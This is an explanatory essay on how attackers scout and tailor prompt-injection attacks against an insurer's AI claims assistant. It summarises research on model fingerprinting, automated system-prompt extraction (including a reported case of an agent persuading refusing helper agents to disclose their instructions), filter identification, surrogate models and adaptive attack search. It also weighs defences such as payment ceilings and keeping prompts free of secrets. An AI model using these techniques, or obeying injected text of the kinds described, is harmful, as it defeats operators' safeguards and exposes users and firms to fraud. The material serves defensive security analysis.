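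A newsletter essay, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, argues that the history of the addresses behind the larger campaign GreyNoise reported rules out well-meaning researchers, and that defenders can no longer dismiss attacks on AI as something only security testers imagine. The point about intent is fair, but hostile probing of this kind is still generic. The essay uses "targeting" to mean looking for AI systems regardless of who owns them, and it judges the attacker to be opportunistic and after money.

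Elzer and colleagues found that 65% of the addresses visited only one of the four decoys. They suggest this happened because large scanning operations spread their work over many addresses, rather than because visitors selected particular decoys. The decoys also were not linked to any identifiable company. An attacker interested in one particular insurer would have no reason to visit an anonymous Ollama server in a Frankfurt data centre, so studies like these would miss that attacker even if targeted reconnaissance were common.

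The lists could still help someone choose a victim. Herley's targeted attacker needs a visible sign that a victim is valuable, and having a chatbot is a poor one. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the Ollama servers it observed advertised models able to call tools, which is a better sign because such models may be able to reach files or other programs. Johannes Ullrich of SANS told IT Brew that an attacker who knew which company owned an exposed model could ask it for the drawings of a particular aeroplane. However, neither GreyNoise nor Zenity traced an entry on such a list to a later attack on a chosen organisation.

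### An inventory of what outsiders can see

The insurer can run the same searches on itself. It should look up its domain in the certificate logs and its address ranges in Shodan and Censys, then read its job advertisements, papers, app and public code as a stranger would. It also needs to check what suppliers and former employees have published, because much of the detail useful to an attacker will be on sites it doesn't control.

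For each item, the insurer can ask who outside the company needs it.

| What outsiders can see | Who needs it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI settles some claims without a person | Customers | Keep it public |
| The 500-euro ceiling | Almost nobody | Advertise fast payment without the figure |
| The names of the base model and filter | Some job applicants | Describe the skills in general terms, and vet supplier case studies |
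| The invoice format and the remarks field | Garages | Put the documentation behind a login, but assume that thieves have it |
| The system prompt and tool definitions in public code | Nobody | Remove them and replace any passwords |
| A test server open to the internet | Nobody | Take it offline or require a login |

EU data protection law requires firms to tell people about fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The insurer can explain to a customer what evidence the assistant uses without naming the base model or publishing the system prompt. The insurer also has reasons to disclose some information voluntarily. Research papers help it recruit, and a published contact lets outsiders report flaws.

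Keeping the remaining items secret protects less than it seems to. In the worked example, a tailored attack succeeded with probability 0.4, so every extra 1,000 euros of research raises the thief's break-even prize by 2,500 euros, or five payouts. If an AI agent does that research for 100 euros, the increase is only 250 euros, or half of one payout. Removing supplier names from job advertisements is worth doing because it costs almost nothing, but the payment ceiling has to work even against a thief who knows exactly what it is.

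Deleting a page does not reliably undo a disclosure either. Web archives may keep copies, and the only safe assumption about a leaked password is that somebody has it. Certificate logs are permanent by design, but the insurer can avoid adding server names to them by using a wildcard certificate, which covers all the servers under a domain without listing each one.

Whatever information the insurer removes, outsiders will still be able to tell that an AI agent manages its inbox. MITRE's description of active scanning includes emailing a company's service address and checking the reply for signs of an AI agent. A detailed answer to a windscreen claim, sent 40 seconds after the email arrived at three in the morning, would be a strong sign.

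## Reconnaissance by questioning the system

A thief who suspects that software answers the insurer's claims email can learn more by sending it questions. The replies give clues to the software's base model, instructions, connected files and tools, and filter. Unlike reading job advertisements, asking questions leaves traces in the insurer's records.

### Which base model is answering

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it, as *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found. Few of the models tested could identify themselves, and those that could usually gave only their family, such as Llama or Phi, and not the version. Others named the wrong model, usually because developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

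Fingerprinting means identifying the model behind a system from its answers. LLMmap, an early tool for fingerprinting finished applications, sends eight fixed questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever system prompt and settings the operator has chosen. Pasquini and colleagues used questions about the model's own training, requests that a model should refuse, ethical questions, and garbled or multilingual text. Refusals are useful because their wording varies between models and a system prompt rarely changes it. A model's answer about the size of its training data can be distinctive even if it is invented.

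A small neural network then matches the answers to a known model. The researchers trained it on simulated applications built on 42 model versions, and tested it with system prompts and settings absent from the training data. It identified the correct version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. An attacker can add a new model to the reference list without retraining the network, though accuracy for such models was 81%.

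Once the attacker knows the version, they can download or rent the same model to practise on.

Later researchers tried to use fewer questions. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a program that learned which of LLMmap's questions to combine and reached 93.89% accuracy with three.

Such figures probably overstate how well fixed questions work on commercial services. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) retested LLMmap on newer models behind 18 system prompts, ten of them long ones in the style of real services. With 27 candidate models, LLMmap's first guess was right 36.6% of the time. In an easier version of the test, it was right 57.4% of the time. ZeroPrint, a method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), scored 48.1% on the harder version and 78.2% on the easier one.

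LLMmap's questions are also very different from a customer's. When Li and colleagues put an off-topic filter in front of the 18 services, the filter rejected 133 of 144 attempts.

AdaptPrint, a method for identifying the model behind a service, uses questions about the service's own subject. For each starting question, the attacker sends the target only two messages, the question and a follow-up based on the answer. The attacker then has each candidate model answer the original question, continue the target's answer from partway through, and answer the follow-up after reading the whole exchange. The candidate whose responses are closest to the target's in wording and meaning is the best guess. A hidden system prompt interferes less with this method because the target's answer already reflects the prompt, and the candidates work from that answer.

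With three starting questions, or six messages to the target, AdaptPrint's first guess was right 80.6% of the time. With one starting question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time. The model queries cost about $0.044 per target, and the off-topic filter rejected only 3 of 54 starting questions. A thief could try to fingerprint the insurer's assistant with six ordinary-looking emails about a cracked windscreen.

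The 27 candidates included many small, cheap models and none from Anthropic, so the test provides little evidence about services that run on the strongest closed models. AdaptPrint is also less reliable if a service sends different requests to different models. Retraining a model only partly hides its origin. Li and colleagues tested two specialised versions of a Llama model under six settings each, and AdaptPrint identified the original model in 8 of the 12 cases.

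Fingerprinting has honest uses too. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to each question and compares how two models' answers shift, to test whether one model derives from the other. A developer could use this to find unlicensed copies of its model. Customers can also use fingerprinting to check whether a supplier is delivering the model they pay for, though *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that suppliers can fake a fingerprint.

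Operators can't easily hide which model they use without making the service worse. Pasquini and colleagues replaced any answer that mentioned a model's name or contained a standard refusal. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but an attacker could restore most of it by asking other classes of question. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* proposes rewording every answer while keeping its meaning, which also made LLMmap much less accurate. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint against filters but not against rewording.

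### What the system prompt says

Fingerprinting identifies only the base model, which many firms may share. The insurer's own rules for settling claims are in the system prompt.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for questions that make a model disclose such instructions. Their tool, JustAsk, is an AI coding agent with 28 fixed questioning strategies, half of which use a single message and half a conversation. Some ask for the information in an unusual form, such as another language or a data format, which the model's training against disclosure may not cover. Others try to persuade the model, for example by claiming authority, flattering it or moving from small requests to larger ones.

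After each attempt, the agent has to decide whether to repeat a strategy that has worked or try one it knows less about. It gives each strategy *s* a score, called an upper confidence bound, and picks the highest:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the success rate of strategy *s* so far, N is the total number of attempts so far, and nₛ is the number that used *s*. The constant *c* sets how strongly the agent favours strategies it has rarely used. Zheng and colleagues set *c* to √2 and allowed 20 attempts per model.

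Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. One strategy has worked in three out of five, so it scores 0.6 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 5), or about 1.56. Another has failed in its only attempt and scores 0 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 1), or about 2.15. The agent tries the second strategy again, because one failure is little evidence against it.

The rule cannot score a strategy that the agent has not yet used, because nₛ would be zero, and 20 attempts are too few to try all 28 strategies. This seldom mattered in practice, because the first attempt succeeded against 85% of the models.

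Zheng and colleagues report that JustAsk recovered the system prompts of all 41 commercially available models they tested. The 12 closed models took 4.8 turns on average, where a turn is one message and its reply. The 23 open models took 2.4, and six community fine-tunes, which are open models that other people have retrained, took 1.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

### Did JustAsk really recover 41 prompts?

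For most of the 41 models, nobody outside the supplier knows the true system prompt, so the researchers measured how closely the answers agreed with one another. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the closest possible match. They scored answers to the same strategy and answers to different strategies, and counted an average of 0.7 or more across the two as a success.

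A model can give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, yet all eleven count as successes. The success rate also depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 100% to 73.2% at 0.8 and to 46.3% at 0.85.

Zheng and colleagues graded 68% of the recoveries as "weak semantic", meaning a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and harmless. Most modern models could write that from their training alone. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to suppliers' programming interfaces. On such interfaces the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to find. The 11 turns with GPT-5.2-Codex ended in a template that the agent had requested as a fictional example.

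The results are more convincing where the prompt is known. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, consists of a main agent and several helpers. The main agent disclosed its instructions when asked, then used JustAsk's strategies to persuade the helpers, which had at first refused, to disclose theirs. One helper's recovered instructions scored 0.94 for similarity to a version others had extracted from the program's files. JustAsk scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI has published for Grok, 0.872 against that of Google's Gemini CLI, a programming tool with public source code, and only 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI.

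JustAsk can therefore recover the substance of real system prompts, including some from widely used products. The 100% figure is better evidence that models describe themselves consistently.

Sophisticated questioning also improves only modestly on plain requests. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent making plain requests scored about 0.80 however many attempts it had. JustAsk scored 0.756 after three attempts, 0.867 after five and 0.889 after ten.

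### Defences against extraction

Zheng and colleagues gave four models known system prompts and compared three levels of protection. The simple defence asked the model not to share its configuration. The attack-aware defence was a 2,500-character warning that described JustAsk's strategies and told the model to refuse when it recognised one.

| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
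|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average similarity to the true prompt | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the simple instruction reduced similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly increased similarity.

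These results also cast doubt on using agreement between a model's answers to measure their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's answers scored 0.874 for agreement in the earlier test, but only 0.600 for similarity to its true prompt in this one. The prompts differed between the tests, so the comparison is rough.

The defences may work better than the percentages suggest. The researchers built the known prompts from material that JustAsk had extracted earlier, so the prompts contained much the same general principles a model might recite anyway. Some of a similarity score of 0.587 may therefore not come from a leak, and the score does not mean that 58.7% of the secret leaked. However, the attack-aware defence had the advantage of a complete list of the strategies it would face.

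Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, take a different approach and search for protective wording automatically. Their method adds a short text S to the end of the system prompt P and looks for the version that solves

minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ.

L measures how much of the prompt the model leaks under attack, U measures how well it still does its ordinary job, and τ is the lowest acceptable U. A language model proposes five versions of S. The researchers test each against 50 extraction attempts and a set of ordinary questions, then show the best versions and their scores to the language model, which writes five more. This continues for up to ten rounds.

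Jawad and Brunel then attacked three OpenAI models with questions they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of attempts in which the answer preserved the full meaning of the system prompt, as judged by a language model. The output filter blocks any answer that repeats five consecutive words of the prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
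| "Do not reveal" instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Output filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Output filter, when the attacker asks for another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| PSM | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| PSM, when the attacker asks for another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

PSM did not noticeably harm the models' ordinary answers, and it needs no access to their internals, which would suit the insurer because it rents its base model. However, Jawad and Brunel did not test attacks that develop over a conversation, the kind JustAsk used to get past the most resistant models. Their judge also did not count partial leaks, though a thief may need only the one sentence about when a claim goes to a person.

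### Which tools and data are connected

A system prompt often describes the tools a model can use, so extracting it can also reveal those tools. The Claude Code prompts showed how work was divided among helpers, including one that could only read files and another that ran commands under detailed safety rules.

An attacker can also infer what the system is connected to from what it does. If the insurer's assistant mentions a two-year-old claim that the customer had not brought up, it can evidently search old claim files. If money arrives ten minutes after an email, the assistant can probably release payments. The attacker can learn both without asking a suspicious question, though testing the payment tool requires a claim that the insurer will pay.

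Direct questions are quicker but less reliable. A model that names the wrong developer could also list a tool it doesn't have. In Zenity's McKinsey-style exercise, the attack relied on the agent's answers, and its success confirmed that they were right.

Questioning a system can expose its data as well as where that data is stored. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) argue from simulations that an attacker could piece together a confidential document by asking questions that each look harmless.

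### What the filter blocks

An attacker learns less from a filter than from a model because a filter's decision is usually only yes or no. A refusal could also come from the base model instead of the filter, and the attacker may not be able to tell the difference.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, found a way to tell which safety filter an AI system uses. Filters make different mistakes, so the researchers used an optimisation program to find harmless texts that one known filter flags as unsafe but other filters and models accept. If a system refuses those texts, it probably contains that filter. To test for a filter on the system's output, they had it repeat the text in its answer.

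They compare the system's refusal rate, r, with the rate at which the known filter rejects the same texts on its own, rₜ:

match score = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)²

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose the filter alone rejects 90% of the texts. If the system refuses 81%, the score is 0.81 and the filter is probably there. If the system refuses only 45%, the score is 0.25 and the filter probably isn't there.

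Yang and colleagues built 22 test systems from two language models, each with one of ten filters or none. For each of four open filters, the method correctly detected every time whether that filter was checking the input. The method works only if the attacker has a copy of the filter to analyse. The insurer's vendor may keep its filter private, although the researchers also aim to recognise filters that developers have adapted from open ones.

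An attacker who can't identify a filter may still be able to copy its behavior. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia et al., 2025) describes training a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the target, to reproduce the filtering decisions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The surrogate generates responses, the target scores them, and the surrogate is trained on the scores. The program then generates more examples like those where their decisions differ most. The paper reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in query costs.

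The insurer's assistant would be much harder to copy this way. General chatbots will score a text on request, but scoring texts isn't part of a claims assistant's job. The researchers also started with 3,600 jailbreaks and 4,200 prompt injections as training examples. Sending thousands of hostile emails to a claims inbox would probably attract attention long before the copy was accurate.

### How much the insurer should rely on secrecy

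In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply the same rule to systems in general, which should stay safe when their design is known. The key can remain secret because it is small and its owner can change it after a leak.

Security should not depend on keeping a system prompt secret, because the model has to read the prompt to do its job and anyone who can question the model may learn what it contains. Zheng and colleagues conclude that operators should treat system prompts as public. Their evidence is weaker than the 100% figure suggests, but the conclusion is still sound because the insurer cannot know which question will reveal the prompt next.

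The system prompt should contain no passwords, and no rule in it should be the only thing preventing a loss. The 500-euro ceiling meets the second condition because the payment software enforces it.

Some secrets in a system prompt are harder to replace. If the prompt tells the assistant to accept windscreen claims under 200 euros without a photograph, a thief who reads it can submit false claims for 190 euros without any prompt injection. Fraud investigators have reason to keep such criteria secret. The insurer can make the rule less useful to a thief by having a person review a random one in twenty small claims, because even a thief who knows about the check can't tell which claims will be reviewed.

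If the system prompt is secret, an attacker has to extract it by sending messages that the insurer can keep and examine. An attacker who finds it in a public code repository can prepare the whole attack out of the insurer's sight. This is a better argument for secrecy than the added cost to the attacker, which is small when fingerprinting a target takes a few cents' worth of queries.

Jawad and Brunel also tested a decoy, a false instruction placed before the real prompt, but it was less useful. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate of polite requests for the prompt from 32% to 40%.

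### When the injected prompt does the reconnaissance

An attacker can also leave some questions until after gaining entry to the system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injections with malware and divides such attacks into seven stages. In this scheme, reconnaissance comes after entry, rather than before it as in an ordinary intrusion. The injected text gets the model to examine what it has access to, such as files, other agents, databases and long-term memory, and then to choose the next step based on what it finds.

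Questioning the system is useful to an attacker who does not know which system will read the text. Instructions hidden on a web page might reach a shopping assistant, an office assistant or a programming agent. An instruction to forward emails would fail in a system without email, but an instruction to first check what the system can access could let the attack adapt to all three.

An attacker who has studied a specific target can skip the stage of finding out what the assistant can do. A thief who already knows that an insurer's assistant searches claim files and approves small payments can write instructions for those tools in advance. The injected text is then shorter, and an assistant handling a claim for a cracked windscreen doesn't have to run unrelated searches that could reveal the attack.

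Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026, and identified this kind of reconnaissance in only one. In that case, from August 2024, the injected prompt made the model examine the application and choose its actions based on what it found. Those actions included altering a database table. The low count fits their explanation that most attackers prepare for a known application. It may also reflect how the cases were selected, because most are demonstrations in which researchers had picked a product and studied it first.

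Reconnaissance after entry makes generic and targeted attacks harder to tell apart. An attacker could place one text where many assistants will read it and use each victim's own model to identify what is worth taking. The attacker would need no prior knowledge of any victim, and the victims would pay for the computing.

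## Fitting the attack to the system, and how much that adds

After reconnaissance, a thief may know the insurer's base model, the gist of its system prompt and which filter it uses. The thief still needs text that passes the filter and that the model treats as an instruction from the insurer. A generic attack reuses wording that has worked against other systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the wording using knowledge of the target's defence.

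Attackers can tailor an attack to a system by practising on a private copy, by sending variations to the live system and keeping the ones that do better, or by training a second model to write the attacks. The effect on their chance of success is harder to determine, because tests comparing tailored and generic attacks usually change other things at the same time.

### Practising on a copy

An attacker with a surrogate model, a private stand-in for the target, tries texts on it until one works reliably enough to send. The feedback can be very detailed, because the attacker can run the surrogate as often as they like and, if the model is open, read its internal numbers. The target receives only the finished attack. If the surrogate differs from the target in a way that matters, the attack may not transfer, meaning that it fails on the real system.

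Researchers at the firm Silent Break Security gave an early demonstration in 2019 against the security company Proofpoint's email filter. The filter gave each message a numerical score and wrote details of it into the message's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the flaw, anyone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" classifier. A machine-learning program trained on enough emails and their scores can predict the score of an email it has never seen. The researchers studied their copy to learn what earned a good score, then wrote malicious emails accordingly. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry on the case, classes it as an exercise and reports that the emails got past the live system.

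Proofpoint intended the scores for its customers, but its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could obtain them. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server might return the message as undeliverable, with the header containing the scores still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to reject invalid addresses earlier and said they could also remove the header without weakening the filter.

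Proofpoint rated the flaw low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the researchers had copied an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. These objections are reasonable, although Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. A copy of one component goes out of date, and an attack that beats that component may still fail against the others.

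The case also shows why a score is more useful to an attacker than a verdict. A sender who sees only that a message was blocked learns that it failed, while one who sees the score improve slightly after changing a word also learns that the word mattered. The insurer should therefore keep its filter's scores out of replies, error messages and returned mail.

A copy of the insurer's assistant would need less machine learning than the copy of Proofpoint's filter, because the thief can rent the same base model and write dummy tools for searching claims and making payments. The copy would be least reliable in the details the thief had to guess, such as the settings of the insurer's filter or the layout of the retrieved claim files. Microsoft's Azure team checked its examples on the live service for the same reason.

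### Searching by repeated queries

An attacker who cannot build a good copy can practise on the target itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them by how the target reacts, selects the most promising and uses them to improve the next proposals.

In the search program that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model reads the attacker's goal and a selection of earlier attempts, along with the target's reactions, and writes eight new candidate attacks. The program puts each candidate into the data that the target reads and records what the target does. A second language model then rates from 1 to 10 how close the result came to the attacker's goal. The program keeps a varied collection of good candidates so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea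 that almost works. It stops when it succeeds or after 800 queries, though it seldom made progress after the first 100 to 200.

The rating is essential because if the program received only a success or failure for each attempt, nearly all the early attempts would look equally bad and the search would amount to guesswork.

A thief who emails the insurer gets much less informative feedback than this. The thief sees the assistant's reply and whether any money arrives, but not which tools the assistant considered using or how the filter classified the message.

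### Training a model to attack

Nasr and colleagues also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, whereas a search changes only what the model reads. They began with a language model that had no safety training and gave it the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. Each session had five rounds, and in each round the model proposed a text and received the defended system's answer and a score. After 32 sessions on a case, the training program adjusted the model so that it would be more likely to produce the kind of text that had scored well.

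Part of the score usually came from the target's own probabilities, which show how close it was to giving the answer the attacker wanted, so the attacker can see progress long before an attack works. Normally only someone running the target or a copy of it can see these probabilities, so this method suits an attacker who has a copy of the defence. Training ends when the score stops rising or the attacker's computing budget runs out.

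An attack can improve suddenly. Data Sentinel, one of the defences, gives a detector model a secret key to repeat while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. The attacking model did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final text passed the check and still switched the system to another task, which the system performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

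Training can also reward the wrong thing. Against another defence, StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases, but a criminal would discover the problem only when the attack failed.

An older method uses a model's internal numbers to choose which word to change next. It requires full access to the model or an open copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider it unreliable for language models, but it succeeded in 96% of cases against a defence called RPO, compared with 98% for the trained attacker.

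### How far tailored attacks outperform generic ones

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published one of the clearest comparisons, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich. In each test the agent carries out a user's task and comes across a hidden instruction in the data.

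CAISI and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of tasks in the simulated office, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%. The teams had not used the held-back tasks to develop the attacks, so the gain can't come from fitting the wording to those tasks.

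Some of the gain may come from novelty, though. The existing attacks were public, so Anthropic could have trained the model to resist them. A new attack written with no particular model in mind might also have succeeded more than 11% of the time, but CAISI did not test one.

Nasr and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 published defences, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters and checks that depend on a secret. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the 12. The trained attacker beat both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, in every case tested.

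The search program produced the most direct comparison, on 80 AgentDojo cases. The generic attack in the table is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Generic attack | Tailored search | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
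| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard (a filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the generic attack completely, so anyone who tested only that attack would have concluded that both defenses worked. The search still succeeded in most cases, usually within a few dozen queries. PIGuard held up better than the other defenses, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

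The table overstates the value of tailoring because the template got one attempt per case, while the search got up to 800. The difference between 0% and 89% therefore reflects both the tailoring and the extra attempts.

One result helps to separate the effect of persistent querying from that of knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the generic template beat MELON in 23% of cases. The search, which queries the system repeatedly, reached 76% with no information about the defence. It reached 95% once the researchers told it how MELON worked, because it then looked for wording that would trigger the injected action only in the first run. Persistent querying added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence added another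 19. These figures come from one defence and one model, but they suggest that an attacker who can query a system freely gains most of the benefit without knowing how it is protected.

People did better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who did not know which defences they faced. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the participants and the search program attempted, the program succeeded on 69%, while at least one participant succeeded on each. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

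Single attempts rarely worked, even in that contest. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six model settings tested. The rates are also noisy. More submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a filter called PromptGuard in front of it (23.8%) than without the filter (9.3%), probably because the people attacking each setup differed in skill.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios no wording could have added a step to the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks, but they limit what tailoring an attack can achieve, as does the insurer's payment ceiling.

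### Attacks that carry over without tailoring

CAISI's attackers had practised only in AgentDojo's simulated office, but their new attacks also worked in its travel, banking and Slack settings. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment. If so, an attacker could get most of the benefit of tailoring by fitting the attack to the base model that systems share.

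Larger tests in 2026 examined whether attacks also carry over from one model to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The participants tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as open a garage door or put a flaw into a program, without the agent's reply to the user revealing the attack. The contest website hid the models' names, so participants had to adapt to each model by watching how it behaved.

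Of 271,588 attack attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness depended more on who made the model than on how capable it was.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks usually transferred from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

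If the target's own model isn't available, an attacker should therefore choose a surrogate that is harder to fool than the target. Practising on a weak open model is the cheapest and most private option, but it teaches an attacker little about fooling a strong one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses this one-way pattern, and attributes the attacks that work widely to weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

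The evidence for this pattern is limited because forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

Some attacks needed hardly any changes between scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 near-identical texts that had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All came from a single participant, who framed the task as a simulation and altered only small parts of the text from one scenario to the next. Such an attack is close to generic, though the attacker still needs to know what the agent should do.

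In the worked example, 9,000 of the 15,000 euros went on components that many insurers share. The transfer results suggest that the shared portion could be larger, at least for getting a model to obey. They are less informative about the filter, because the contest tested models and not complete deployments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has added a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agent software in production use. The bounty comes closer to testing complete deployments.

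Newer models also resist old attacks better, which limits how long a transferable attack stays useful. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original contest, was vulnerable to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What test attackers know that outsiders do not

In most of these tests the attacker knew much more than a stranger emailing the insurer would. Gray Swan's participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, and could see some of the tools the agent had used. They also knew the exact action they had to trigger, down to details such as which email the agent should mark as read. Dziemian and colleagues write that a real attacker would have to learn such things through separate reconnaissance. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

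Even as an upper bound, the figures leave out attacks that adapt to the agent's answers over a conversation. The participants could not do this, but a thief who emails the insurer's assistant can. Someone making an ordinary claim could also steer the exchange over several days before sending the attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers even more advantages. When the search program attacked a filter, it usually had access to the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Proofpoint's headers had exposed the same kind of feedback. The researchers also assumed a large computing budget and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They defend these choices on the same grounds as Kerckhoffs.

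That is a sound way to test a defence, because a vendor can't know who will attack it or what they will know, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a particular outsider will succeed. An intruder who has copied the insurer's system prompt and tool definitions, and who owns the same filter, would start with nearly the same advantages as a test attacker, while a thief who has only read two job advertisements would have far fewer.

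Attackers still need reconnaissance, even though CAISI found that attacks worked in unfamiliar settings. In each of those settings, the attacker could name the desired action in the injected text. An attacker who does not know that an assistant can make payments, for example, would not think to request one.

### What repeated attempts add

Much of the tailored attacker's advantage comes from being able to try again. Lohn's formula, reduced to a single defence that fails with probability p, gives the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds:

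P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The term in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k tries fail. If p is 2%, a single try will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 35 tries and reaches 87% at 100.

Anthropic has reported how prompt-injection results for its recent models vary with the number of tries. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Google did not publish comparable figures. The table collects results from Anthropic's 2026 model system cards. The tests differ, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

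| Test | Model | Tries allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 4.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Claude Mythos Preview, with extended reasoning | 100 | 6.1% |
| Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
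| Gray Swan's injection test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan's injection test | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

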